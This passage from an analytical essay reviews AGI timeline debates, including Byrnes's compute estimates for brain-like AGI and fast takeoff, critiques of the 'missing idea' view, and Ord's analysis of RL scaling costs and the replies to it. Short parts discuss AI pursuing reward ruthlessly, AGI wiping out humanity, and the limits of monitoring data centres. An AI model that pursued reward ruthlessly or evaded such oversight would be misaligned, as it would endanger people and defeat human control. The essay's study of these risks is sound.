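Byrnes guesses that AGI with human ability and speed will need about one gaming graphics card, even for training it from scratch. He also says it will take 1,000 times less computation than companies were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this comes to 2 × 10^22. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100s or so, which together do about 10^16 operations a second:

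(2 × 10^22) / 10^16 = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days

This is close to his own estimate of a couple of weeks. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost about $11,000. (His guess for a single gaming card is "many months". At 10^14 operations a second, a typical speed for such a card, 2 × 10^22 operations would take six years, so his figures agree only roughly.)

Erdil's estimate for a human education, 10^24 operations, is fifty times higher than Byrnes's. Byrnes bases his estimate on his own opinions about what the brain computes, which few people could check. But even Erdil's amount would take 1,000 H100s only twelve days and cost about $560,000. So if somebody finds an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, computing power will hardly be an obstacle on either estimate.

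Byrnes also gives an unusual estimate of how much research it would take to get from the first impressive system of the new kind to superintelligence. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, and reads AI 2027 as requiring millions.

Byrnes thinks the hard work comes at different stages for language models and brain-like AI. A language model acquires human knowledge with little effort, so it is useful early and its makers then improve it laboriously. Brain-like AI would start without human knowledge, as AlphaZero did, and have to learn for itself. Few people would take notice of it until it could do something that language models cannot. By then, Byrnes thinks, its developers would have solved the hard problems. They could give it more neurons, speed it up, and make copies that pool what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

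In 2014 Nick Bostrom summarised the speed of takeoff with a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In AI 2027, AI gets steadily harder to improve (its recalcitrance rises), but the effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) grows even faster because AIs contribute. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so takeoff would be fast even if the effort stayed the same. The takeoff he expects is as sudden as the 2008 "foom" but doesn't require AI to improve itself.

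Byrnes expects AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and would not rule out this happening in a single training run. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, before anyone has put a weaker version to use.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt replied with a version of Christiano's argument, that somebody would first build an inefficient version of the new AI and run it on a huge cluster, perhaps combined with a language model. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also didn't think a simple core implied a short research programme. About 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took many years of research to get this far.

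He also examined the comparison with AlphaZero. He put a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player, and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above it. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, he estimated that ten times more computing power adds 2 to 4 standard deviations. If it adds s, then crossing the gap takes

10^((7.5 − 2)/s)

times more computing power.

| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Extra computing power needed |
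|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times |
| 3 | 68 times |
| 2 | 560 times |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt gave a range of roughly 30 to 300 times. The last row uses the rate he expects around the time AIs match top humans.

Multiplying Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 operations by 300 gives 6 × 10^24, less than a third of what GPT-4 used. Multiplying them by 38,000 gives about 8 × 10^26, close to the size of the largest training runs. So this range would hardly slow anyone down if Byrnes's starting figure is right.

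Greenblatt mostly doubts the starting point. He thinks the first version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human lifetime to match top experts, and that removing this inefficiency would take a while. He puts a lifetime at 3 × 10^23 operations, so the first version would need 3 × 10^26, which only a few companies could afford. A further 30- to 300-fold increase would require 10^28 to 10^29 operations, so progress might have to wait for new chips.

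Byrnes replied that he thought adding imitation to a brain-like AI would hinder it, just as a person would learn less if she reflexively repeated whatever she heard. If the combination turned out no better than a language model, he said, it would not count against his claim, because his 30 person-years begin only when the new AI does something impressive that language models can't. This makes the claim harder to refute but less informative, since any amount of work could come before that point.

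Greenblatt had also noted that Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes suggested that today's language models are like those older programs and the new algorithm would be like AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that, on that comparison, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work and their successor would use vast computing resources, which is quite different from a brain in a basement.

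Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be partly useful. Someone replied that engineers also developed the steam engine in small steps, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in.

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note about the many small improvements that have made language models more efficient. He thinks people exaggerate these improvements, and that the real ones come mostly from language models' heavy use of data and computing power, so brain-like AI would not need to repeat them. This helps his case a little, but new technologies usually work badly and cost a lot at first, and he gives no strong reason to expect brain-like AI to be an exception.

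### What follows for policy

If Byrnes is right about computing power, tens of thousands of people around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is public. Knowing what every large data centre is running would make governments only slightly safer. He is most afraid of researchers who experiment with small models and post their results online, and he thinks trying to regulate them is a waste of time. The United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway, and the courts found the rules unconstitutional.

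He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace those models with another kind of AI. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too, and describe their own work as making AI more controllable or robust. Byrnes believes that most of them are sincere but mistaken. He imagines the campaigners replying that people had warned about AGI in general since Alan Turing, 75 years earlier, and that almost nobody listened until the warnings were about products they could see. He admits he doesn't have a good answer.

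Many alignment researchers hope that AIs will eventually help with their work. Byrnes thinks that any brain-like AI good enough to help could invent superintelligence much more easily. He therefore thinks people would have to do the safety research before brain-like AI looks important, which is why he studies the brain now. He doesn't think it matters much to this work whether AGI is 5 or 25 years away.

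The case against monitoring data centres depends heavily on Byrnes's dispute with Greenblatt. If the first dangerous version needs 3 × 10^26 operations, governments could anticipate it by monitoring a handful of companies, at least until someone made it more efficient.

### How long until the next breakthrough?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new idea. He estimates how long that idea will take to arrive with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer appeared nine years earlier, so he expects an equally important breakthrough in about nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.

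To derive these figures, suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a years have passed, the next breakthrough comes within t years when that share is more than a/(a + t). The chance of this is

P = t/(a + t)

P is 1/2 when t = a, and 1/4 when t = a/3. The formula gives the following results for three breakthroughs on Alexander's list.

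| A breakthrough as important as | Year | 25% chance within | Even chance within | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 74% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 61% |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 30% |

Alexander uses the first two rows. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, so it should need no more than another breakthrough of that size. Someone who thinks AI went wrong earlier would have to use the last row, where the chance reaches 25% after twenty years.

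The rule has not done well on Alexander's own list. In 1976, it would have given a 79% chance that another breakthrough like the one in 1967 would come before 2010, but the next one, deep learning, came in 2010. In 2009, it would have given only about a 2% chance of a breakthrough the following year. Two cases can't refute a rule that allows such a wide range of outcomes, but they suggest that the date of the last breakthrough is little help in predicting the next one.

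A breakthrough as important as the transformer might also fail to provide what AGI needs. If the chance that it does provide this is only 50%, the 25% drops to about 12%. Ideas may also be getting harder to find, but Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, soon with help from AIs, will more than make up for this. He doesn't expect a long wait between the idea and its use, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist.

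Byrnes seems a little more cautious than this. In October 2025 he objected to an Effective Altruism Forum post that he read as giving a new paradigm less than a 0.1% chance of producing AGI within seven years. He said he would not have bothered to reply if the figure had been "less than 20%". Alexander's formula gives 30 to 44% over the same period, but only for the breakthrough itself. Byrnes also pointed out that somebody may have had the right idea ten years ago, in which case much of the work might already be done.

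Alexander adds that if language models stop improving, companies will try all the alternatives they already have until one works, and progress will continue from there at about the old rate. He and Byrnes therefore agree that the need for a new idea is little reassurance that AGI is far off. But Byrnes thinks that once somebody has the idea, progress would be far faster than at any time in the language-model era.

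### His view after the models of 2026

By 2026 companies were training language models heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. This looks more like learning from experience than imitation does, so it could undermine Byrnes's view. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, from July 2026, he grants that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice. But he compares it to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest, meaning that imitation still contributes far more to the models' abilities.

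He illustrates this with a made-up task that a random network would solve once in 10^100 attempts. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Measured in bits, or doublings of the chance of success, imitation contributes

log₂(10^−3 / 10^−100) ≈ 322

and reinforcement learning contributes

log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10

He also cites a study in which models without this training could usually solve the same problems as models with it, if they had up to about a thousand attempts. He warns that the study is old and did not use the best models. Researchers at NVIDIA reported instead that models without the training cannot solve some problems in any number of attempts. Byrnes suspects that those problems just have many steps. A model with a 10% chance of getting each of 20 steps right succeeds on average once in 10^20 attempts. If training raises that chance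 to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time, without having learned any new idea.

Commenters objected that bits are a poor measure of importance. They noted that learning by imitation which pastry a particular bakery is famous for adds information to a model without improving its reasoning. They also argued that companies would not devote so much of their training computation, perhaps 20%, to reinforcement learning if it added little. Byrnes agreed that the small change is valuable. But he argues that nothing has yet built into a language model a large body of new knowledge comparable to what AlphaZero gained in 72 hours, when it went beyond centuries of human play. When language models prove new theorems, he says, mathematicians can understand the proofs with concepts they already have.

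The distinction also explains why he thinks brain-like AGI would be so dangerous. His rule of thumb is that AI that gets its abilities from imitation behaves roughly like people, with all their faults, while AI that gets them from reinforcement learning pursues its reward ruthlessly. He classes the brain's learning as a kind of reinforcement learning, so he expects brain-like AGI to be ruthless unless somebody works out how to prevent it. He thinks language models are also becoming more ruthless as companies train them more heavily with reinforcement learning.

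In the comments in July, Byrnes wrote that humans can do a kind of "figuring things out" over long periods that language models can't, "not now and not ever". But he finds it hard to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models will not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He is less sure whether they could wipe out humanity without being able to survive afterwards. He leans towards no, but wants far more people to work on that risk.

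## Other researchers who expect AGI from an undiscovered idea

Some people in the community agree with Byrnes that AGI needs an idea nobody has found yet, but they base their arguments mostly on what language models do rather than on the brain. They are as afraid of AGI as he is. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen writes in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that if AGI comes in five years everyone dies, because nobody will have solved alignment by then. Thane Ruthenis expects everyone to die, by default, less than a year after somebody finds the missing approach.

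Benson-Tilsen has a practical reason for arguing about when AGI will arrive. He thinks funders who expect it within ten years give nothing to projects that would take thirty years, such as making people more intelligent, and that people then stop proposing such projects.

### What they think is missing

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue from July 2025 with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from coming up with it oneself, even if somebody else had it first. He thinks children mostly come up with ideas themselves. A child works out what a chair is and later attaches the word "chair" to it. He thinks language models mostly copy. They can combine their concepts in new ways, but they can't reshape them to fit a new context as people do, and he doesn't think endless further training of the same kind would change that.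 He believes a general intelligence needs several algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very rich search and which researchers mostly lack.

Ruthenis puts more weight on staying coherent through a long project. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, he pictures a model's abilities as small, scattered regions in the space of all problems, each surrounding a problem whose solution was in the training data. This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, which would be strange in a person. A long project leads the model further from anything it has memorised, so software agents broke down once a program became complex. He also thinks users contribute much more than they notice. When someone brainstorms with a model, the person picks out the good ideas, and Ruthenis says the model alone would pick them no more often than chance.

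He argues that if language models had any seed of real autonomy, AutoGPT would have brought it out in early 2023, when people first tried to turn these models into agents with a very simple set-up. This argument works only if abilities appear all at once, but an ability can also start out too weak to be useful and grow with training, as the reliability of coding agents did.

A cognitive scientist writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 criticised the evidence about AI models' abilities more than the models themselves. Psychologists check that a test predicts performance on other tasks before they rely on it, but hardly anybody had done this for AI benchmarks. When researchers gave the models new maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and every other model scored under 5%, which suggested that they generalised poorly beyond their training data. The writer gave no probability for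 AGI, but was not convinced that it would arrive within three to five years.

He was answering William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who had argued that the total research effort of AIs was growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. He objected that their comparison counts better chips and software for the AIs but ignores the better tools that human researchers get each year. One of the two agreed that AI was unlikely to beat every human at every cognitive skill by 2030.

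Kaj Sotala stated his conclusion in the title of an April 2025 LessWrong post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*. Arguing from particular failures is difficult because the next model may not make them. Someone at a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski compared fixing such failures to whack-a-mole, and argued that anyone who expects superintelligence soon should also expect failures that nobody has noticed yet. Demski accepted the comparison but thought it favoured him, since companies that fail to fix a problem can try again.

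### Why success at a hard task may prove little

Benson-Tilsen thinks we can't infer that a language model that talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, has a feel for the objects it describes or could recognise them in a new setting, because it may produce its sentences in a different way from a person. Someone who talks sensibly about the subject almost certainly has that feel and could recognise the objects elsewhere.

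Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 20% of students understand a subject, that those who do pass the exam 90% of the time, and that the others pass 5% of the time. For a student who passes,

P(understands) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

Now suppose that a model without understanding would pass 70% of the time, because it has read many similar answers. Replacing 0.05 with 0.7 gives only 24%. A pass is now very weak evidence of understanding, even though the exam is as hard as before.

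Benson-Tilsen expects these other paths because developers train models on tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples, while he thinks deep understanding shows mostly in work that is slow and hard to score. Evolution had no such bias, since it could favour a genetic change that improved a brain's thinking over twenty years as readily as one that helped within half a second. He concludes that when language models began to write fluently, people rightly decided that AI had become surprisingly general, but should also have decided that fluent writing takes less general intelligence than they had thought.

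This argument could explain away almost any success. Demski worries that people will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen did name three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years:

- invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times)

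On the third, Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. The best models reached GPT-2's level. Benson-Tilsen took this to mean they did much worse than modern models. Demski thought it was a good result for such small budgets, and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level. Neither argument settles much without the larger experiment.

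### From missing ideas to dates

Benson-Tilsen gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the first 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45% chance in the following 45, with a median of about 2075. He says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. When asked about his timelines much later, he said his views had changed little and that his median was definitely after 2035.

If he had to build a model, he would start by mixing Erlang distributions. These describe how long it takes for k events to happen when they arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year:

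P(k ideas within t years) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

He gives no values for k or λ. If the field finds one such idea per decade on average, the formula gives these results.

| Ideas still missing | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 7 years |
| 2 | 26% | 80% | 17 years |
| 3 | 8% | 58% | 27 years |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% | 47 years |

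If five ideas are missing, the median is close to his. But someone who doesn't know how many are missing has to average over the rows, and weighting the four equally gives about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. To get down to 3 to 10%, he has to believe that many ideas are missing or that they come much less often than once a decade. He seems to believe the second, since he says most researchers never have such an idea and the lucky ones have one.

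Ruthenis thinks AGI needs only a few more insights. In *A Bear Case* he guesses that they will take 5 to 15 years, which means 2030 to 2040. In the comments he gives about a 20% chance that somebody builds something out of language models that takes off. His range includes the median forecast from the February 2026 summit, so he disagrees with the community more about how AGI will arrive than about when.

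Demski began the dialogue with about an even chance of superintelligence by around 2030 and ended at about 30%. He admitted that his timelines depend on whom he talked to last, and range from a few years if it was Kokotajlo to decades if it was Benson-Tilsen. He would put the chance of superintelligence at no more than 10% if the only change by July 2030 were training runs 568 times larger. The rest of his estimate came from the possibility that AI companies would change their methods. They had recently done so twice, first by training models to chat and then by training them to reason, and he thought one or two more changes might produce AI that could help find the next one faster.

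He doesn't think this AI would need to be creative. He argues that AI research has always had more ideas than people to implement them, and that a professor's vision can keep graduate students busy for thirty years. If models could find, combine and implement everything people have already published, researchers might need only a few more years. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up research, but thinks the companies are mostly working on the wrong things, so speeding them up doesn't help. He gives their current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

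### Scoring "A Bear Case"

Ruthenis made more checkable predictions than the others. For example, he mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2025. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

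The table includes his dated predictions and a few undated ones that matter to his case.

| Prediction in March 2025 | Due | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other views of AI progress lose their plausibility | End of 2025 | Failed | Wiblin describes programmers finding that agents worked in December 2025 |
| AI beats FrontierMath | End of 2025 | Not decidable | QbitAI dates the fall of the hardest tier to September 2026, but Epoch added that tier after he wrote |
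| GPT-5 is a smaller advance on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 was on GPT-4 | GPT-5's release | Not decidable | Wiblin recalls public disappointment, while Lee reports that it managed three-hour tasks |
| Models up to GPT-6 bring only subtle conveniences and meaningless benchmark gains | 2029 | Failed | Faisal reports week-long tasks for GPT-6 Astra, and Willison describes OpenAI's median researcher spending about $600 a day on AI |
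| Training on checkable tasks does not carry over to other work | None | Not yet decidable | METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but TechFeed reports large gains at running a simulated business |
| AI raises productivity mostly as a tool for people | None | Met so far | Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research |
| Current methods produce no AGI and no autonomous engineers worth ten people | 2030s | Not yet decidable | METR puts Anthropic's pace at nearly twice its historical rate |
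| A different approach produces AGI | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet decidable | The period has not begun |

The verdict on GPT-6 needs qualifying because Ruthenis was writing about models trained on ever more text, while GPT-6 Astra may owe much of its ability to other kinds of training. But he also expected reinforcement learning to produce little beyond reliable tools for fixed tasks, so his overall forecast was still too low.

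Both failed predictions erred in the same direction, and those that haven't failed are mostly about later years or work that is hard to measure. A commenter complained in 2025 that Ruthenis would change his mind only once language models were practically AGI. Another defended him, arguing that the tests AI had not yet passed really were close to AGI. If so, evidence against his view would arrive at about the same time as AGI, leaving little warning.

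The one exception he allowed was AI solving mathematics. He wrote that if this happened, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold.

### Original thought or a very wide search?

FrontierMath alone doesn't meet that condition. Its problems have definite answers that their authors already know, so a model can solve all of them without adding anything to mathematics. FrontierMath results do, however, make the forum writer's 25% figure look very out of date.

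The counterexample that AI found in 2026 to the unit-distance conjecture is better evidence, because nobody knew it beforehand. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. A counterexample has to beat the grid by more than he thought possible.

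The model's answer can be read as original thought, because mathematicians had known the question for eighty years and the model had no existing answer to copy. It can also be read as a wide search over known techniques. A model that has read every branch of mathematics can try combinations that few people would know enough to try, and it can discard the failures when a problem has a clear standard of success.

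Benson-Tilsen had allowed for results like this. In the comments on his timeline post, he expected AI to do very impressive things on problems that people can solve with concepts they already have. He thought AI would struggle to invent new concepts and then think in terms of them, and said it would be "pretty crazy" if a model had been the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature. Byrnes makes a similar distinction when he says that mathematicians can understand AI's proofs with existing concepts. By this test, a steady supply of definitions that mathematicians want to use would count for more than a disproof.

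Another commenter doubted that the two readings differ much. He thought creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people do this faster and start with better concepts. Even the deflationary reading may be enough to affect timelines. If AI can search all known techniques well enough to settle an old conjecture, it might do the same for AI design, which is close to what Demski predicted.

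ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player copes with unfamiliar games without being told the rules. Humans can solve all of them, while the best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gives two scores for the same model on the same day in September: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

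Ruthenis argued that language models would not need so much handholding if they were really intelligent, and the 37-point gap could be an example of that handholding. But better context management doesn't give a model the rules of a game, so the ability to work them out was probably there already. Even a score of 62.7% is hard to explain by memorised answers, so the result is stronger evidence of generality than most exams. It also comes close to the test Erdil proposed in 2023, when he said he would shorten his timelines if an AI could quickly learn an unfamiliar kind of video game.

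The games are still short and easy to score, so Benson-Tilsen would expect companies to make progress on them. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is closer to the work he has in mind because the models had to decide what was worth measuring. They produced nothing METR's staff could use.

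## Toby Ord on the cost of scaling and wide uncertainty

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about the biggest risks to humanity, has two independent reasons for expecting AGI later than most of the community does. In essays from 2025 and 2026, he argues that AI companies made their recent progress by spending in ways they can't sustain, and that nobody should be confident about the date of AGI when so many informed people disagree about it. He doesn't claim that AGI needs an undiscovered idea.

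### One bit for a million tokens

Until about 2023, companies improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of human text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more computing power than the one before. GPT-4.5 took ten times more than GPT-4, but OpenAI quietly retired it, and companies turned to reinforcement learning (RL). Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains why he expects scaling RL to achieve less.

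A model picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, so a token it could not predict at all would give it about 16 bits of information. Most text is fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that for most of pre-training each token provides about 3 bits. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its roughly 10^13 tokens of training text, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

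In RL on a task that a program can check, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it passed. If it passes with probability p, the result provides

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when p is one half. When DeepSeek's R1 model solved competition maths problems, it wrote about 12,000 tokens for each. For the longest tasks that OpenAI's o3 could manage in METR's tests, Ord guesses about a million.

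| Source of information | Bits per token | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3 | |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens, half of which pass | 0.0001 | 30,000 times less |
| Attempts of 1 million tokens, half of which pass | 0.000001 | 3 million times less |
| Attempts of 1 million tokens, 99% of which pass | 0.00000008 | 37 million times less |

The last row matters to a company that wants a reliable model, because a model learns little from training on tasks it nearly always gets right.

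These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A program can give partial credit, which provides more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly ever is. Byrnes's critics made a similar objection to his count of bits.

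RL has obviously worked despite all this. Ord's best guess is that it makes a model very good at the tasks it is trained on but does little for anything else. One DeepMind agent could beat any human at Go but could not even play tic-tac-toe. Pre-training on the whole internet taught models thousands of things their makers had not planned, and Ord expects RL to teach fewer. If he is right, benchmark scores now exaggerate general progress. Wiblin considers this one of the biggest open questions about timelines and says outsiders still know almost nothing about how far RL on checkable tasks improves other abilities.

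### What the gains cost

RL also teaches a model to make use of much longer reasoning. Companies pay for training once, but they pay for inference (running the finished model) every time somebody asks a question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains due to longer reasoning from the other gains due to RL. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model he assumed it was built on, and asked how much better Sonnet 3.7 would have been if both models' answers were the same length.

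| Benchmark | Points gained at the same length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning made the model up to 30 times as expensive to run. Using the same data, researchers at Epoch AI had attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. But they credited training alone for the model's improvement with reasoning switched off, although its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the older model's.

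In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated the returns to more RL from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. On a maths benchmark, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. RL therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases in computing power for the same gain, or 10,000 times more where inference needs 100. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this, as the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

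He then estimated how much more RL would match one step between GPT generations. Earlier research suggested that 100 times more pre-training is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the number of tenfold increases from three to six gives an estimate of about 1,000,000 times more RL.

The first gains from RL were almost free, because companies had started with so little of it. Let r be the computing power spent on RL as a share of pre-training. A tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost of training by

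(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

When r is 1%, this is 1.09, an increase of 9%. When RL uses as much compute as pre-training, it is 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 chips, so a millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip with five data centres the size of Grok 4's, and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

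Ord examines inference costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which asks how much an AI agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. He reads the costs off a METR chart on which a human software engineer costs $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5) to $40 (o3). But o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could succeed at half the time. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord compares the METR trend to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. He acknowledges that the correlation was weak, that he had data on only a few models, and that METR's estimates of the OpenAI prices may have been too high.

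On this basis, he forecast "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026. He thought companies could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again. After that, he thought scaling might matter about half as much as it had.

### Epoch's reply on falling prices

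Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL pays off largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but disputes how long the resulting costs last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that this estimate may make small models look better than they are, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

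Ord was describing the price of the newest abilities, and Epoch the price of last year's, so both could be right. Together they imply a delay. If an ability costs c times as much as a human when it first appears, and its price falls by a factor of f each year, AI becomes competitive after

ln c / ln f years

If AI costs $350 an hour and a human costs $120, c is 2.9 and the wait is six to eight months. Even an ability that cost 100 times as much as a human would become affordable in two to three years. So if prices keep falling this fast, the costs Ord describes would delay the date when AI becomes economical for a given job, but not by decades.

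Epoch also thinks the 10,000-fold figure rests on very little data. One complaint, that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts, seems weak, because *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of Ord's essay, cites a copy with relative numbers that confirm his reading. A better objection is that RL methods improve. Epoch cites a smaller experiment in which one method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in computing power. If companies have since doubled the slope of the o1 chart, the 10,000-fold increase falls to 100-fold, and the million-fold increase needed for a GPT-sized step falls to 1,000-fold.

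*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, by a LessWrong reader, adds that companies get more from the same budget every year. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective computing power grows tenfold every 1.6 years with no increase in spending. At that rate, a hundredfold effective increase in pre-training takes a little over three years, while Ord's millionfold increase in RL takes almost ten. Progress would continue if companies could scale only RL, but it would be much slower.

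### Three percent of the human cost

Redwood Research argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that people were confusing two reasons why AI uses more tokens. An AI may use more tokens on the same task, or it may be doing a larger task, which would also take a human more hours. AI becomes less affordable only if its cost rises as a share of the human cost. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 had not raised that share, although it illustrated the point with invented data.

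Anders Cairns Woodruff then looked at real data from METR's benchmark and, according to Wiblin, found that the cost of completing a task with AI had stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) had drawn on Ord's essays to say that more than two-thirds of the gains in reasoning models came from extra thinking time, and that the world didn't have enough chips to achieve similar gains that way again. Woodruff's analysis led him to withdraw much of this in July. He cautioned that it was one analysis of one benchmark, but no longer expected inference costs to hold AI back much in the next few years.

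Ord's calculations partly account for the difference between larger tasks and more expensive ones. He compared the two Claude models on the same questions, so larger tasks can't explain the extra tokens, and he calculated hourly costs by dividing by the time a human would need. His most economical costs range from 0.3% to 33% of the human wage, so 3% is well within his range. Woodruff's result instead contradicts the upward trend in hourly costs, which Ord based on a handful of models and some doubtful prices.

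If the 3% figure is right, companies could also let a model think for about 30 times as long on an important problem before it cost as much as a person. Wiblin points out that this would be a one-off gain and sometimes a small one.

### Ord's numbers in late 2026

The calculation of bits per token is sound, but it gives only an upper limit. The 63 to 92% shares are still reasonable for the two models Ord studied, but those date from the start of the reasoning era, and the shares may not apply to later models. The formula for the rising cost of RL is simple arithmetic, and it still holds if companies find better algorithms, though they would get more for their money. The 10,000-fold figure is a rough reading of one company's early method. The millionfold figure is weaker still, because it combines that reading with another rough exchange rate. It now looks doubtful that hourly costs are rising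 exponentially.

Later evidence also counts against Ord's starting point, that pre-training had stalled. Wiblin thinks Anthropic trained Claude Mythos from scratch as the largest model yet, and repeats a rumour that it is about five times the size of the previous Opus models. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Mythos brought six months of progress in three, before progress returned to its earlier pace. A larger pre-training run also leaves more room for cheap RL, since a company that spends five times more on pre-training can do five times more RL before its RL spending catches up.

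Customers have so far paid for the extra inference. A reader had asked Ord whether a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth more than twice as much. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. At 70%, customers pay more than three times what the answers cost to produce. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are buying progress at unsustainable prices.

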